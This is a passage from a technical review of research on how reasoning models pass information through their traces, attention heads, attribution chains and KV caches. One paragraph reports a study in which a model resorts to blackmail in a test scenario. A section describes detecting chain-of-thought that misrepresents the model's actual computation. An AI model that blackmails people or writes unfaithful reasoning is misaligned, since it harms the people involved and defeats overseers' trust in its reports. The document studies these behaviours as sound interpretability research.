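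They did test the general route by activation patching. One prompt asked whether a pentagon has 5 or 6 sides, and a matching prompt asked about a hexagon. They replaced the residual vector at the trace token that gave the number with the one from the other run, one layer at a time. On a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1 (the answer flips completely), the effect reached about 0.5. The text was unchanged, so the effect had to come through the cached keys and values. Patching the trace stopped having an effect in the middle layers, at about the depth where patching the answer's own tokens began to have one. This suggests that heads in those layers, which are roughly where the reasoning-focus heads are, carry the result from the trace to the answer. But the test replaced whole residual vectors, so it does not identify which heads are responsible.

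### Heads that appear during training

Researchers can check whether reasoning training creates the heads that read back by comparing a reasoning model with the ordinary language model it was trained from. Bogdan and colleagues gave their traces to the Qwen model before distillation and compared its receiver heads with those of the reasoning model. In the reasoning model, these heads gave the most attended sentences up to 1.8 times as much attention. They found no such difference between the Llama reasoning model and its base model, so the effect may not be general.

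They also switched off heads in the Qwen reasoning model, which has 1,920 of them. On 32 problems, the model normally answered 64% correctly. Switching off the 128 strongest receiver heads made no significant difference. Switching off 512 cut accuracy to 28%, compared with 37% when they switched off other heads in the same layers. Receiver heads do seem to matter more than others, but only when over a quarter of all heads are off, so no small set of them appears to be essential.

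In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) followed individual attention heads through training. At each stage, they estimated which heads and MLPs contributed most to the output and compared this circuit with the original model's. They counted a head as emergent if it appeared only in the trained model's circuit.

In a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model, supervised training on written solutions activated many new heads. About half had emerged after 100 steps, and most were still active at the end. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that rewards correct answers, activated a few heads and later dropped many of them. The number of new heads rose and fell with the reward. On a small Llama model, however, GRPO activated many more heads after step 500, which Park and colleagues think may reflect that model's weaker starting ability in mathematics.

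It is less clear what the emergent heads do. Switching off five to ten of them in a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model reduced its score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 30.0% to 26.6%, or one problem out of 30, and its score on the 2025 competition from 26.6% to 16.6%. The same change to the 7-billion-parameter version raised its 2024 score from 40.0% to 53.3%. Park and colleagues take this as a sign that some emergent heads confuse the model.

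The way they chose the heads may also matter. They built the circuits by contrasting the openings of the reasoning model's answers, such as "Okay, so I have this problem", with those of the original model, so some heads may reflect the style of a reasoning trace more than the reasoning. They also didn't consider where a head attends when choosing it, so these heads may not be the ones that read earlier sentences.

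### When the test changes the mechanism

The causal tests above all change something and observe the effect. *Schrödinger's CoT*, a 2026 paper by Kang, Musker and colleagues at Brown University, gives a reason to doubt that such tests reveal how the model works when nobody intervenes. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, add pairs of three-digit numbers in steps. In one trace, they changed the 511 in "511 + 30 = 541" to 611 and checked whether the model then wrote 641, which follows from the altered text, or 541, the original result.

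Across five such steps, the model followed the altered text only 39% of the time on average. At one of the last steps, it just had to copy the final sum, yet it copied the altered number only half the time. The written steps may still have been part of the calculation, because the change evidently affected more than the number under study. When the researchers let the model continue, it explicitly corrected the error in 73% of the 60 continuations they labelled by hand.

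To find out how, Kang and colleagues concentrated on the second addition and controlled the attention weights:

| Attention weights during the altered run | Model followed the altered number |
|---|---|
| Free to change | 21.1% |
| Fixed to those from unaltered runs on other problems | 73.3% |
| Fixed to those from altered runs on other problems | 14.7% |

With the attention pattern of an ordinary run, the model usually relied on the written number. When the number was wrong, attention moved elsewhere and the number lost most of its influence. The last row is a control showing that fixing the attention weights does not by itself make the model follow the text. Changing the residual stream layer by layer gave similar results. The model was most likely to follow the altered number if the change came in layers 5 to 19, which fits early layers detecting an inconsistency and later attention avoiding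 it.

The objection applies more to suppression than to receiver-head scores, which involve no intervention but also cannot show causation. When the mask hides a sentence, the softmax redistributes that sentence's share of attention to other positions, and the model may recover the information from the question or a later restatement. A small effect could then mean that the sentence didn't matter, or that the model found a substitute it would not normally use. Researchers saw similar compensation between heads in the Aunt Sally experiment.

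Resampling should have less of this problem, because the model writes the replacement sentence itself and so has no foreign error to detect. Macar and colleagues found evidence for this in the blackmail scenario. Inserting a handwritten sentence that expressed doubt or raised ethical concerns, or a sentence taken from another trace, barely changed how often the model resorted to blackmail. When they instead resampled until the model produced a sentence with the intended meaning at that point, some of these sentences eliminated blackmail.

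Resampled sentences had a less clear advantage over handwritten ones on mathematics problems. They had no visible effect on the next stretch of text in 32% of cases, compared with 9% for handwritten sentences, although their average effect was slightly larger. The researchers suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context than a strategic consideration does.

Kang and colleagues' evidence is also narrow. The effect was strongest at the second addition and less clear at most other steps. GPT-OSS-20B may be able to add three-digit numbers without writing anything down, so it could ignore a faulty step and still reach the right answer. A model that needs its trace could not do this as easily. Kang and colleagues still expect the problem to arise in harder tasks, because each step in a long solution is often easy.

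## How can influence be followed through thousands of generated tokens?

Hiding or deleting a sentence shows which later sentences depend on it, but a fact in the question may reach the answer only through a long series of intermediate results. An attribution graph can't trace such a series, because it explains one output and treats all the earlier text as fixed input.

### The break at each sampled token

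Attribution methods work backwards from an output and estimate how much each input contributed to it. They need an output that changes smoothly, such as a token's probability. Sampling draws one token at random, and a small change in the probabilities either leaves that token in place or swaps it for another. An attribution graph for the answer therefore stops at the tokens of the trace. Each of those tokens needs its own graph, so a trace of a thousand tokens needs a thousand graphs.

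Tracing influence through generated tokens quickly takes more compute as the text gets longer. *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* (2026) recomputed attribution for each generated token with the preceding text as context, but capped each graph at 512 features and covered at most 32 target tokens.

The break also distorts attribution. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (2026), which introduces a faster attribution method called FlashTrace, notes that older tools tend to credit the model's intermediate reasoning instead of the original input. A model often writes its result just before the answer, so direct attribution from the answer mostly credits that sentence, with little or no credit for the facts behind it.

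Researchers can follow influence through generated text without explaining the random draw of each token. They keep the text fixed and explain the log probability that the model gave to each token it wrote. This gives links between tokens, which they can then chain. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a study of models that reason in continuous vectors, also measures influence on a fixed answer text, because sampled text varies so much between runs that the estimates become unstable.

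### Chaining the links

Suppose a prompt has two tokens, p1 and p2, and the model writes g1, then g2, then the answer. An attribution method has worked out how much each new token draws from each earlier one, as shares that add up to 1:

| Token written | From p1 | From p2 | From g1 | From g2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | | |
| g2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | |
| Answer | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

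Direct attribution gives p2 a score of zero, although p2 influenced both of the tokens that the answer mainly relies on. Chaining replaces each generated token with its own sources. Half of g2 comes from g1, so g2 draws 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5 from p1 and 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5 from p2. The answer then draws

$$p_1:\; 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.64, \qquad p_2:\; 0 + 0.3 \times 0.2 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.36.$$

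Three paths lead from p2 to the answer. The path through g1 alone contributes 0.06, the path through g2 alone contributes 0.24, and the path through g1 and then g2 contributes 0.06.

For a longer text, one puts the shares in a matrix $A$, with a row for each token and zeros in the rows of the prompt tokens. The matrix $A^2$ then holds the contributions of all paths with two links, $A^3$ those with three, and so on. The total is

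$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}.$$

The sum ends after finitely many terms because every link runs forward in the text. The matrix also gives scores for the generated tokens. In the example, g1 has a total of 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.6, the same as g2, although g1's direct share is only half of g2's.

### Testing the chain

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, call this method CAGE. It can start from any attribution method that explains a single prediction. Walker and Ewetz set negative scores to zero and divide each row by its sum, which produces shares like those in the table. They also score whole sentences instead of tokens, so a trace of 144 sentences needs 144 rows rather than several thousand.

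They tried it with five attribution methods on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of three to eight billion parameters. For comparison, they also used the methods in the usual way, adding up the output's direct scores for the prompt and ignoring everything in between. In the main test, they replaced prompt sentences with end-of-text tokens, starting with the highest-scoring sentence, and tracked the probability of the original output. Good scores make the probability drop early, so a smaller area under the curve is better.

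Chaining improved this measure, and a variant of it, in all 120 comparisons. The average gain was 11% to 16%, depending on the dataset and model size. The comparisons share data and models, so they amount to far fewer than 120 independent tests. The test also checks only how the prompt sentences are ranked, so a chain that ranked them correctly but went through the wrong intermediate sentences would score just as well.

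The paper's headline average gain of 40% is in coverage, a different measure. Walker and Ewetz inserted the words "Unrelated sentence." between the sentences of school maths problems. They counted a real sentence as covered if its share of the total score was between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal split among the real sentences. In their illustration, real and unrelated sentences alternate, so a method that gave every sentence in the prompt the same score would cover all the real ones. The measure therefore rewards spreading influence evenly as well as finding the right sentences.

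### All paths or the strongest one

Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, adapted chaining to vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Their method, VTRACE, also adds up every path, but it multiplies each link by a constant $\gamma$ that sets how much long paths count:

$$R = \gamma \widehat{W} + \gamma^2 \widehat{W}^2 + \gamma^3 \widehat{W}^3 + \dots$$

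Here $\widehat{W}$ holds the direct scores between tokens, each divided by the largest. In one example, a police officer's cap was important to the model's answer, and its influence passed through words in the trace such as "wearing" and "badge". Direct attribution ranked the cap 164th among 176 patches of the image. Following only the strongest path raised it to 51st, and adding up all paths raised it to 2nd.

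Attribution methods also tend to rank text above images. Yuan and colleagues correct for this by masking the image, the text and both, and measuring how far the log probability of the response falls each time. Suppose it falls by 3 without the image, by 5 without the text and by 6 without either. The image's share is ½(3 + 6 − 5) = 2 and the text's is ½(5 + 6 − 3) = 4, so they scale the attribution scores to make the image's total half the text's.

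The evaluation compared VTRACE with seven other methods on six visual reasoning benchmarks. With image and text tokens ranked together, VTRACE reduced the area under the deletion curve by 18.0% on average. In the reverse test, which restores the highest-scoring tokens first, it raised the area by 7.1%. These gains combine the effects of the chaining and the correction for images.

*How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026) counts only influence that reaches the answer. It adjusts the links so that no influence appears or disappears along the way, and scores each token by the share of influence that passes through it. *Tokengeist* (2026) applies recursive attribution across the turns of conversations with AI agents. According to *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, going back even one step through the trace makes attribution more faithful.

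But adding up all paths can favour tokens merely because of their position. *RIFT* (Jin, Dong and Li, 2026) showed this inside a single forward pass, where a path runs up through the layers and across positions. A 28-layer network has 28 such paths to the output from the previous token but about $3 \times 10^{27}$ from a token 100 positions back. Attention flow, a well-known method that combines all paths, ranked the tokens exactly from earliest to latest in 383 of 384 prompts on Qwen3 models. Scoring each token by its single strongest path predicted the effect of replacing that token much better, with rank correlations of 0.52 to 0.68.

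Scores based on chains between tokens can have a similar bias. If every generated token drew equally on everything before it, CAGE would correctly give all prompt tokens the same total. But it would give a generated token at position $i$ a total of $1/i$, so one at position 10 would score ten times as much as one at position 100. CAGE's totals are therefore safer for comparing parts of a prompt than for comparing parts of a trace. VTRACE scores a token by multiplying the total for all paths from it to the target by one plus the total for all paths into it. If every link had the same strength, the first factor would grow with distance from the target and the second would shrink in proportion, so all tokens would get the same score.

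The two experiments do not settle whether it is better to follow all paths or only the strongest one. Jin and colleagues used short retrieval tasks, in which the strongest path from the token that held the answer nearly always reached the output in one jump. Yuan and colleagues studied answers that came after written reasoning, where several intermediate words can each carry part of the evidence.

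### What the chain leaves out

CAGE treats negative scores as zero. If p1 raised a token's score by 2 and p2 lowered it by 1, their shares would be 1 and 0, and p2 would wrongly appear to have no effect. Walker and Ewetz tried keeping the negative scores, but some totals grew very large and others flipped sign from step to step. On 100 questions, Qwen 3 8B's deletion score (lower is better) was 0.186 with the usual shares, 0.214 with raw scores, and 0.246 with ordinary attribution.

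Dividing by the row sum also hides how strongly a token depends on the earlier text. Raw scores of 0.02 and 0.01 give the same shares as 2 and 1, so a word that the model would have written in almost any context passes on as much influence as a carefully derived number. In *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, the total size of the attribution was largest for the first one or two generated tokens and then shrank steadily, a pattern that the shares would hide.

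*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the signs by not chaining tokens. It runs the model on the same response twice, once after the original prompt and once after a copy with the chosen tokens masked, and divides the difference in the response's log probability among those tokens. At each operation in the network, it uses the actual change between the two runs in place of a derivative. For example, if an operation multiplies two numbers that are 1 and 1 in the masked run and 3 and 2 in the original, the product rises from 1 to 6. Derivatives taken at the original values would predict a change of 2 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 7. DeltaTrace multiplies each number's change by the average of the other number, which gives 2 × 1.5 = 3 and 1 × 2 = 2, and these add up to the true change of 5.

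On Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace had better (lower) deletion scores than FlashTrace on 10 of 13 tasks, including 0.232 against 0.349 on competition maths. FlashTrace scored better on the other three, which ask for several separate keys from a long text. Because DeltaTrace explains the whole response at once, it gives a prompt word credit for making any sentence in the trace more likely, even if the answer didn't depend on that sentence.

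DeltaTrace splits interactions evenly. Chaining ignores them because it assumes that contributions from different tokens are additive. If a trace states a result twice and either statement would be enough, masking one may change nothing, so both can score close to zero. If the answer needs two facts together, masking either one removes the whole effect, and the shares can't show that neither fact is useful alone.

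Measuring influence on a fixed text also leaves out everything the model might have written instead. For example, removing one prompt word might lower the probability of "thus" from 0.9 to 0.1 because the model now prefers "so". The log probability falls by 2.2, but the answer stays the same. Removing another word might lower the probability of "multiply" from 0.55 to 0.45, where the alternative, "add", leads to a wrong answer. The log probability falls by only 0.2, but the share of wrong answers rises from 45% to 55%. Resampling the trace would rank the second word above the first, but it takes much more compute.

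Errors also compound with each link. If each link assigns a tenth of its weight to the wrong token, about 59% of the influence is still on the right path after five links, but only 12% after 20. Scoring sentences instead of tokens shortens the chains. Ignoring parts of the trace might also shorten them, since *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* reports that only a small fraction of a long trace contributes meaningfully to the answer.

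Finally, a share doesn't show how the influence travelled or which heads or features were involved. When researchers mask a prompt sentence and keep the trace fixed, any change in the answer comes through the cached path, including copies of the sentence's content that attention stored at positions in the trace. Masking one of those positions can remove the same copies, so the chain may count this influence twice, once as a direct link from the prompt and once as a link through the trace.

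### One feature graph for each step

Attribution graphs made of features come closer to showing a mechanism. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, built one for every step of a reasoning trace. They replaced the MLPs of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with transcoders, traced each step back from the model's output, and kept the nodes and edges that accounted for about 80% of the influence. They then summarised each graph in numbers, such as how many features were active, how strongly, in which layers, and how densely they were connected, and used a classifier to predict from these whether the step was correct.

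They used logical expressions, arithmetic expressions and school maths problems from GSM8K. For the two synthetic tasks, they kept a step only if a larger language model and a program agreed on whether it was right. The table gives the percentage chance that the classifier rates a random wrong step as more suspicious than a random correct one, so guessing scores 50.

| Task | Best other method | Trained on the same task | Trained on one other task, best case | Trained on all three |
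|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 58.8 | 75.9 | 61.6 | 65.2 |
| Arithmetic | 76.5 | 92.5 | 69.6 | 90.5 |
| School maths | 62.6 | 70.2 | 57.0 | 70.6 |

The graphs contain information about errors that the model's output probabilities and the simple probes tested do not. But the classifier is not a practical checker, because to catch 95% of the wrong steps, it would also flag 37% of the correct steps in arithmetic and 80% in school maths. It transfers poorly to tasks it has not seen, so the signs of an error differ from task to task.

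Zhao and colleagues call these signs structural fingerprints, but the structure of the graph contributed least. Removing the measures of how the nodes connect lowered the arithmetic score from 92.5 to 90.9, while removing the activations and influence of individual nodes lowered it to 88.3.

The researchers also used a graph to correct an error. Given 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model added 5 and 9, then multiplied 7 by 14 before adding the other 7. The classifier flagged the step, and the graph showed a very active multiplication feature in the last layer. When they set that feature to zero, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and went on to the right answer, 147. In another case, they fixed a mistake by strengthening a feature. These two cases show that such repairs are possible, but not how often they would work.

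Each graph treats the earlier steps as given text, so a set of graphs does not show how a mistake in step 2 led to one in step 9. In *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks*, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2026) instead worked on the connections between steps. They report that repairing the flow of information improved several reasoning models' accuracy in maths, science and coding without retraining.

### Comparing the graphs with the written reasoning

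A trace may be correct and still misrepresent how the model reached its answer. To detect this, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, compare circuits with the text. Their method, CIE-Scorer, has four steps:

1. In each sentence, find the tokens at which the model was uncertain, and keep those whose replacement most changes the sentence and what follows.
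2. Build a small feature graph from these tokens, and have a neural network turn it into a vector. These vectors are the internal account of the reasoning.
3. Average the model's hidden states over each written sentence. These averages are the external account.
4. Connect the sentences within each account, and measure the distance between the two. A large distance marks the trace as unfaithful.

CIE-Scorer classified traces from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as faithful or unfaithful, and it matched human labels on 69% to 78% of the traces in each of four datasets. A language model that judged only the written text did worse on all four, by 3 percentage points on algebra problems and by 17 on questions that invite common misconceptions. Zhao and colleagues' classifier ran out of memory on two of the datasets and scored 68% and 63% on the others. Tracing only selected tokens cut peak memory use by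 about half.

The distance is less direct evidence of a mismatch than it sounds, because both accounts come from the model's activations and training on the labelled traces pushed them far apart for unfaithful traces. Each sentence is linked to the next one, and to later ones in proportion to the similarity of their vectors, so the links don't trace influence. CIE-Scorer is therefore a good classifier that uses circuits as input, but it does not follow a computation from one sentence to another. It also transferred poorly to and from the algebra problems.

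### When the model works out each value

Researchers can also test when a particular value first appears inside the model, without building graphs. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, gave models short chains of equations, such as A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?. The models then wrote out the steps, copying the equations, working out B = 5 and substituting it to get A = 6. For every position and layer, the researchers trained a linear probe on 10,000 problems to read each variable's value. They counted a value as computed once a probe reached 90% accuracy on new problems.

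In Qwen2.5-7B, the best probe before the written steps had an accuracy of 18% for A and 51% for B. Both values became readable only during the steps. In problems with three calculations, each value became readable in the equation that stated it. The pattern held in all nine models tested, which had 3 to 34 billion parameters. A variable that the answer did not need never became readable, and the best probe accuracy for it was 44%.

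They then patched activations between two problems with different numbers, while keeping the written text fixed. Replacing activations in the prompt had little effect on the final answer, but replacing them in the steps often changed it to the other problem's answer. A token depended mostly on recent text: its own equation, the latest equation that stated the necessary numbers, and the latest one that gave a variable's value. Chaining assumes this pattern. The prompt strongly influences the answer, but almost entirely through the steps.

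Replacing the lowest layers' state at a token is nearly the same as replacing the token itself. The patches therefore show that the model uses what it wrote, but they don't separate the effect of the written number from that of any calculation stored with it. The conclusion that the traces are faithful also applies to a narrow case, in which the models saw three worked examples in the same format, solved almost every problem, and handled only single-digit values. In other settings, larger models can add two recalled facts while processing a row of dots, and GPT-OSS-20B often ignored a number that researchers had altered in its trace. When Llama 3.2 3B wrote a wrong value, probes could often recover the correct one from an earlier position.

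### Traces as moves between a few states

Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, give up individual values and describe the general course of a trace. They used three models with two to seven billion parameters on maths, factual and common-sense questions. For each step, they multiplied the matrix of token activations by its own transpose, added the result to the total from earlier steps, and took the 64 largest eigenvalues of that total. These numbers measure how large and how spread out the activations are. A clustering algorithm then sorted the steps into five states. The probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$ is the share of observed moves out of $i$ that went to $j$:

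$$P_{ij} = \frac{C_{ij}}{\sum_{j'} C_{ij'}}.$$

Yu and colleagues read the steps in each state and gave it a label, such as "problem framing" or "answer synthesis". The states occurred in a fairly regular order, which the researchers take as a sign that models follow a structured strategy.

The method itself could produce much of that order. Adding another step to the total can never lower an eigenvalue, so the eigenvalues grow as the trace goes on. The clusters will therefore tend to separate early steps from late ones, whatever the steps contain. The labels also fit the order poorly. In the social reasoning example, "answer synthesis" typically came third of the five and "scenario description" fourth.

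The transition model also assumes that the next state depends only on the current one, so it cannot represent a doubt in sentence 12 that affects sentence 66, as in the base-16 problem. Eigenvalues also leave out the directions of the activations, so two steps with entirely different content can have the same eigenvalues. The five states may help identify traces that take an unusual course, but they do not show what information one step passes to the next.

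## What happens when parts of the cache are deleted or rebuilt?

A model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning keeps keys and values for all of them, and this memory limits how many users one graphics processor can serve. Engineers therefore evict, or delete, cache entries while the model is still writing. Each deletion also tests where the model keeps its state. If the model still solves the problem, either it did not need the deleted entries or the same information survived somewhere else.

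Software can rebuild a complete cache from the complete text. After a deletion, it can't, because the remaining entries may contain information from the deleted words. In 2026, two groups tested how much this matters, and their results seem to conflict. One found that a model lost much of its accuracy when rebuilt cache entries replaced the original ones, while the other found that deleting most of a trace at random did little harm.

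### Rebuilding the entries of a summary

In the Microsoft project *MEMENTO*, Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026) taught reasoning models to work in blocks. After each block, the model writes a summary, and the software then deletes the block's entries from the cache. While writing a new block, the model can therefore attend only to the question, the earlier summaries and the new block. In the training data, blocks averaged about 1,150 tokens and summaries 194.

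The models kept most of their accuracy. On AIME 2026, a 30-problem mathematics competition, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 72.6% this way, compared with 75.2% for the original model, and its cache peaked at about half the original's size. The 8-billion-parameter version fell from 66.8% to 57.3%. Fine-tuning caused some of that loss, since a control model trained on the same traces without summaries scored 64.7%.

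While the model summarises a block, it can still attend to the whole block. The keys and values it computes for the summary can therefore depend on the block, and they stay in the cache after the block is deleted. They could hold details that the summary's words leave out.

To find out whether the model uses such details, the researchers ran the same 8-billion-parameter model under two conditions. In the normal condition, each summary keeps its original cache entries. In the restart condition, the software discards the cache after each summary and processes the question and all the summaries again without the blocks. The text of the summaries stays the same, but the new entries contain nothing from the blocks that the text doesn't state. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, accuracy was 66.1% in the normal condition and 50.8% in the restart condition.

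The model attempted each problem 64 times in the normal condition but eight times in the restart condition. Random variation between attempts gives the difference a standard error of at most about 3.4 points, so the drop of 15.3 points is unlikely to be due to chance on these problems. But 30 problems from one competition are weak evidence about other tasks, and the researchers made this comparison only on the 8-billion-parameter model, which had lost more accuracy from the summaries than the 32-billion-parameter model.

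The summary text is also identical only at the moment of each rebuild, because the model writes its next block using the rebuilt entries, and later blocks and summaries can then differ from those it would have written normally. A mathematics trace in the training data typically had nine blocks, so small losses could add up over the rebuilds. Part of the drop may therefore come from worse text later in the trace.

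The model's training is a bigger problem for interpreting the drop. During fine-tuning, the researchers hid each finished block from the later text, but the summaries' cache entries still carried information absorbed from it. The model practised continuing from these entries and never from rebuilt ones. The drop shows that this model relies on the extra information, but a model trained on rebuilt entries might learn to write fuller summaries and do without it. Kontonis and colleagues describe other systems trained to continue from text alone, including InftyThink and The Markovian Thinker, but they did not train a matching version of their own model that way, so the size of any unavoidable loss is unknown.

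### What the summary's entries contain

The restart test shows that something in the entries helped, but doesn't identify it. Kontonis and colleagues therefore inserted a random five-digit passcode into one block of a real reasoning trace and ran the model over the trace with the usual deletions. They trained a probe, a small neural network, to read the five digits from a summary's keys and values. Guessing would get 10% of the digits right, and no passcode appeared in both the training and test data.

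The table shows the share of digits the probe got right. The summary of the block containing the passcode could attend to the passcode, but the next summary could not.

| Model and summary | Entries of the 4th layer | Entries of the last layer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, own summary | 51.6% | 64.9% | 65.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, next summary | 10.8% | 26.5% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, own summary | 53.8% | 68.7% | 71.2% |
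| Qwen3-32B, next summary | 12.8% | 22.4% | 23.0% |

The summaries' text had nothing to do with the passcode, so the digits must have come from the cache. A probe on a summary written before the passcode scored exactly at chance. The digits could reach the next summary only through the cache entries of the summary before it, and each such hop moves up at least one layer. That fits the near-chance results in the 4th layer, where there is little room for two hops. The probes covered only two layers in each model, so they did not locate the depth at which the signal appears.

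The last layer is also an awkward place to look for useful state, because its cache entries can influence later passes only through the choice of token. The digits must have been in the residual stream below the last layer to get there, but the probe doesn't show whether the model ever used them. If the errors were independent, an accuracy of 65% per digit would recover the whole passcode only about 12% of the time.

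The researchers repeated the test on a four-layer toy transformer trained on blocks of random digits and running sums. The probe recovered 26.2% of the digits from the summary one block later, 21.4% two blocks later and about 13% seven blocks later. This leakage stayed roughly constant during training while task accuracy rose from 77% to 95%. Kontonis and colleagues conclude that the leak comes from the architecture, not from learning. But a model with 77% accuracy has already learned much of the task, so the leak could have developed earlier in training.

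### Deleting entries at random

*Random Attention* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Salesforce, describes a way to limit the size of the cache without summaries or extra training. The method always keeps the prompt, meaning the user's question and the instructions around it. After every 64 new tokens, each attention head deletes randomly chosen entries from the rest of the cache until it is back within a fixed budget. For MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the budget was 1,024 positions per head, about a quarter of a typical trace.

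Most eviction methods instead score each entry by how much it is likely to matter later and delete the lowest-scoring entries. On MATH-500, Qwen3-4B solved 93.9% of the problems with its full cache and 87.4% with random eviction. With each of four scoring methods, it solved between 70.3% and 86.4%. In the main comparison, across three models and tasks in mathematics, science and programming, random eviction was significantly better than a scoring method in 31 of 60 cases and significantly worse in one.

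Random eviction still lowered Qwen3-4B's score on MATH-500 by 6.5 points and lengthened its answers from about 5,300 tokens to 7,100. The model may have used some of the extra tokens to work out evicted information again.

Deleting the prompt as well does far more damage. When Wang and colleagues let random eviction delete it, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 87.4% to 45.9%. Keeping only the most recent tokens gave 84.3% with the prompt and 24.6% without it. Much of the difference between the scoring methods also came from how much of the prompt each one kept. When the three methods that did not already protect the prompt had to keep it, their accuracies differed by at most 2.2 points on MATH-500 and on a set of graduate-level science questions, for both models tested.

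The researchers' explanation is that the question appears only once, whereas a model keeps restating the results it is still using. *ReasonCache* (2025) reports that reasoning models often repeat nearly identical steps, and that the tokens in those steps have similar keys and values. Random eviction could therefore delete several copies of a result and still leave one that works.

### When the model no longer needs the question's entries

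The question's cache entries matter more in some layers than in others. In *Probing the Prompt KV Cache* (Bannihatti Kumar, Arivazhagan and colleagues, 2026), researchers let the model write a chosen number of tokens, then overwrote the prompt's entries from a chosen layer upwards. The replacements were either zeros or entries from a dummy prompt with the same chat formatting but only the letter "a" repeated as its content.

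Qwen3-4B normally solved 90% of the problems in GSM8K. When the researchers overwrote the cache in the top six of its 36 layers before the model wrote anything, it solved 88% with dummy entries but only 48% with zeros. With zeros in the top nine layers, it solved 1%. When they put dummy entries in those nine layers after the model had written 25 tokens, it solved 87%.

So by the upper layers, the model had already extracted the information it needed from the question, either in lower layers of the same pass or through the tokens it had written. But heads in the upper layers still required entries to attend to at the prompt's positions. Setting those entries to zero does not remove the positions, because a key of zeros still gets a score, so each position takes a share of the attention while adding nothing to the output.

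Zeroing the cache in the top nine layers became harmless only after the model had written about 170 tokens. That figure is less informative than it looks because the median answer was 147 tokens long, so in most cases the model had finished before the researchers changed anything.

In the lower layers, the prompt's content did matter. On two models with eight billion parameters, entries from a prompt about a different kind of algorithm did more damage than the dummy entries. This agrees with the results of Wang and colleagues, whose random deletions affected every layer. The tests covered only short answers and models with four to eight billion parameters, so they don't show when a model no longer needs the question in a long trace.

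### A value planted in the trace

Attention heads may provide redundancy, as restating does. When heads delete entries independently, some may keep a token that others lose. In Qwen3-4B, a single head still held 18.8% of the positions between 1,000 and 2,000 tokens old, but 77.6% of those positions were still in at least one head.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the model can use such scattered copies. They inserted a fact, such as "Let zq = 4729", into a real reasoning trace and asked for its value 1,536 tokens later. The software evicted entries 15 times in between. They fed the whole text to the model token by token, so the model could not restate the fact. They chose which of the eight key-value heads would keep the fact and deleted it from the others.

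| Heads that kept the fact | Trials in which the model gave the value |
|---|---|
| Best single head | 3% |
| Second-best single head | 1% |
| Those two together | 60% |
| Three heads | 83% |
| All eight | 99% |

Only three of the eight heads kept a usable trace of the fact by themselves, and those traces were weak. Two heads together did far better than the 4% their separate results add up to. The copies also did not have to be intact. The model gave the value in 33% of trials when the researchers divided the fact among heads so that no head kept two neighbouring tokens, compared with 39% when the same amount of the fact survived as whole sentences.

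This is good evidence that the model can combine copies from different heads, but it hardly needed to on real problems. As a control, Wang and colleagues made every head keep the same random positions, so no head could make up for another's losses. Accuracy on MATH-500 was 87.1%, compared with 87.4% with independent deletions, and the two were also close at half the budget. The planted-fact test also covers only one small model, and the heads that carry a fact may differ in others.

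### Choosing what to delete

An earlier comparison found large differences between scoring methods, which is surprising if random deletion works this well. In *Hold Onto That Thought*, Liu, Palnitkar and colleagues (2025) tested five eviction methods on eight reasoning benchmarks, with cache budgets of 128 to 512 positions. On reasoning models, the best methods kept the entries that had received the most attention. One of these, their version of SnapKV adapted for long answers, solved 72% of GSM8K problems on an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with just 128 positions. The same model solved 70% with the full cache and 6% when it kept mainly the most recent tokens.

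Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found that SnapKV was usually the weakest method. It is hard to tell why the results differ, because the two studies used different models, budgets and versions of SnapKV, and Liu and colleagues stopped every answer at 2,048 tokens. In Wang and colleagues' study, the methods that did best also kept more of the important words from the question, which does fit the account based on the prompt.

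Liu and colleagues also found that small budgets often made reasoning models write more. In one example, a model kept redefining the value of stickers and buttons in a word problem and never reached an answer. *AvoKV-E* (2026), which introduces another eviction method, warns that a wrong deletion can make a model repeat finished work or enter a loop. So a model can sometimes work out lost results again, but it may also fail and keep repeating itself.

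In *Value-Aware Stochastic KV Cache Eviction for Reasoning Models*, Chang, Fu and colleagues (2026) looked at the values instead of the attention they receive. In Qwen3-4B, a few value vectors have an unusually wide range between their largest and smallest numbers. When the researchers deleted the entries with the widest range, accuracy on GSM8K fell to 14.3%, compared with 53.2% for random eviction at the same budget and 88.4% for the full cache. Without those entries, the model got stuck in loops of self-reflection and wrote ungrammatical sentences.

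Chang and colleagues suggest that these values help the model move from one reasoning step to the next. They may, but the broken grammar points to damage to something that all text generation needs, and the experiment doesn't separate these two explanations. When Wang and colleagues later made every method keep the prompt, the value-aware method scored 81.2% on MATH-500, below the 87.4% of random eviction. Deleting all the largest values is harmful, but giving them extra protection didn't help in that test.

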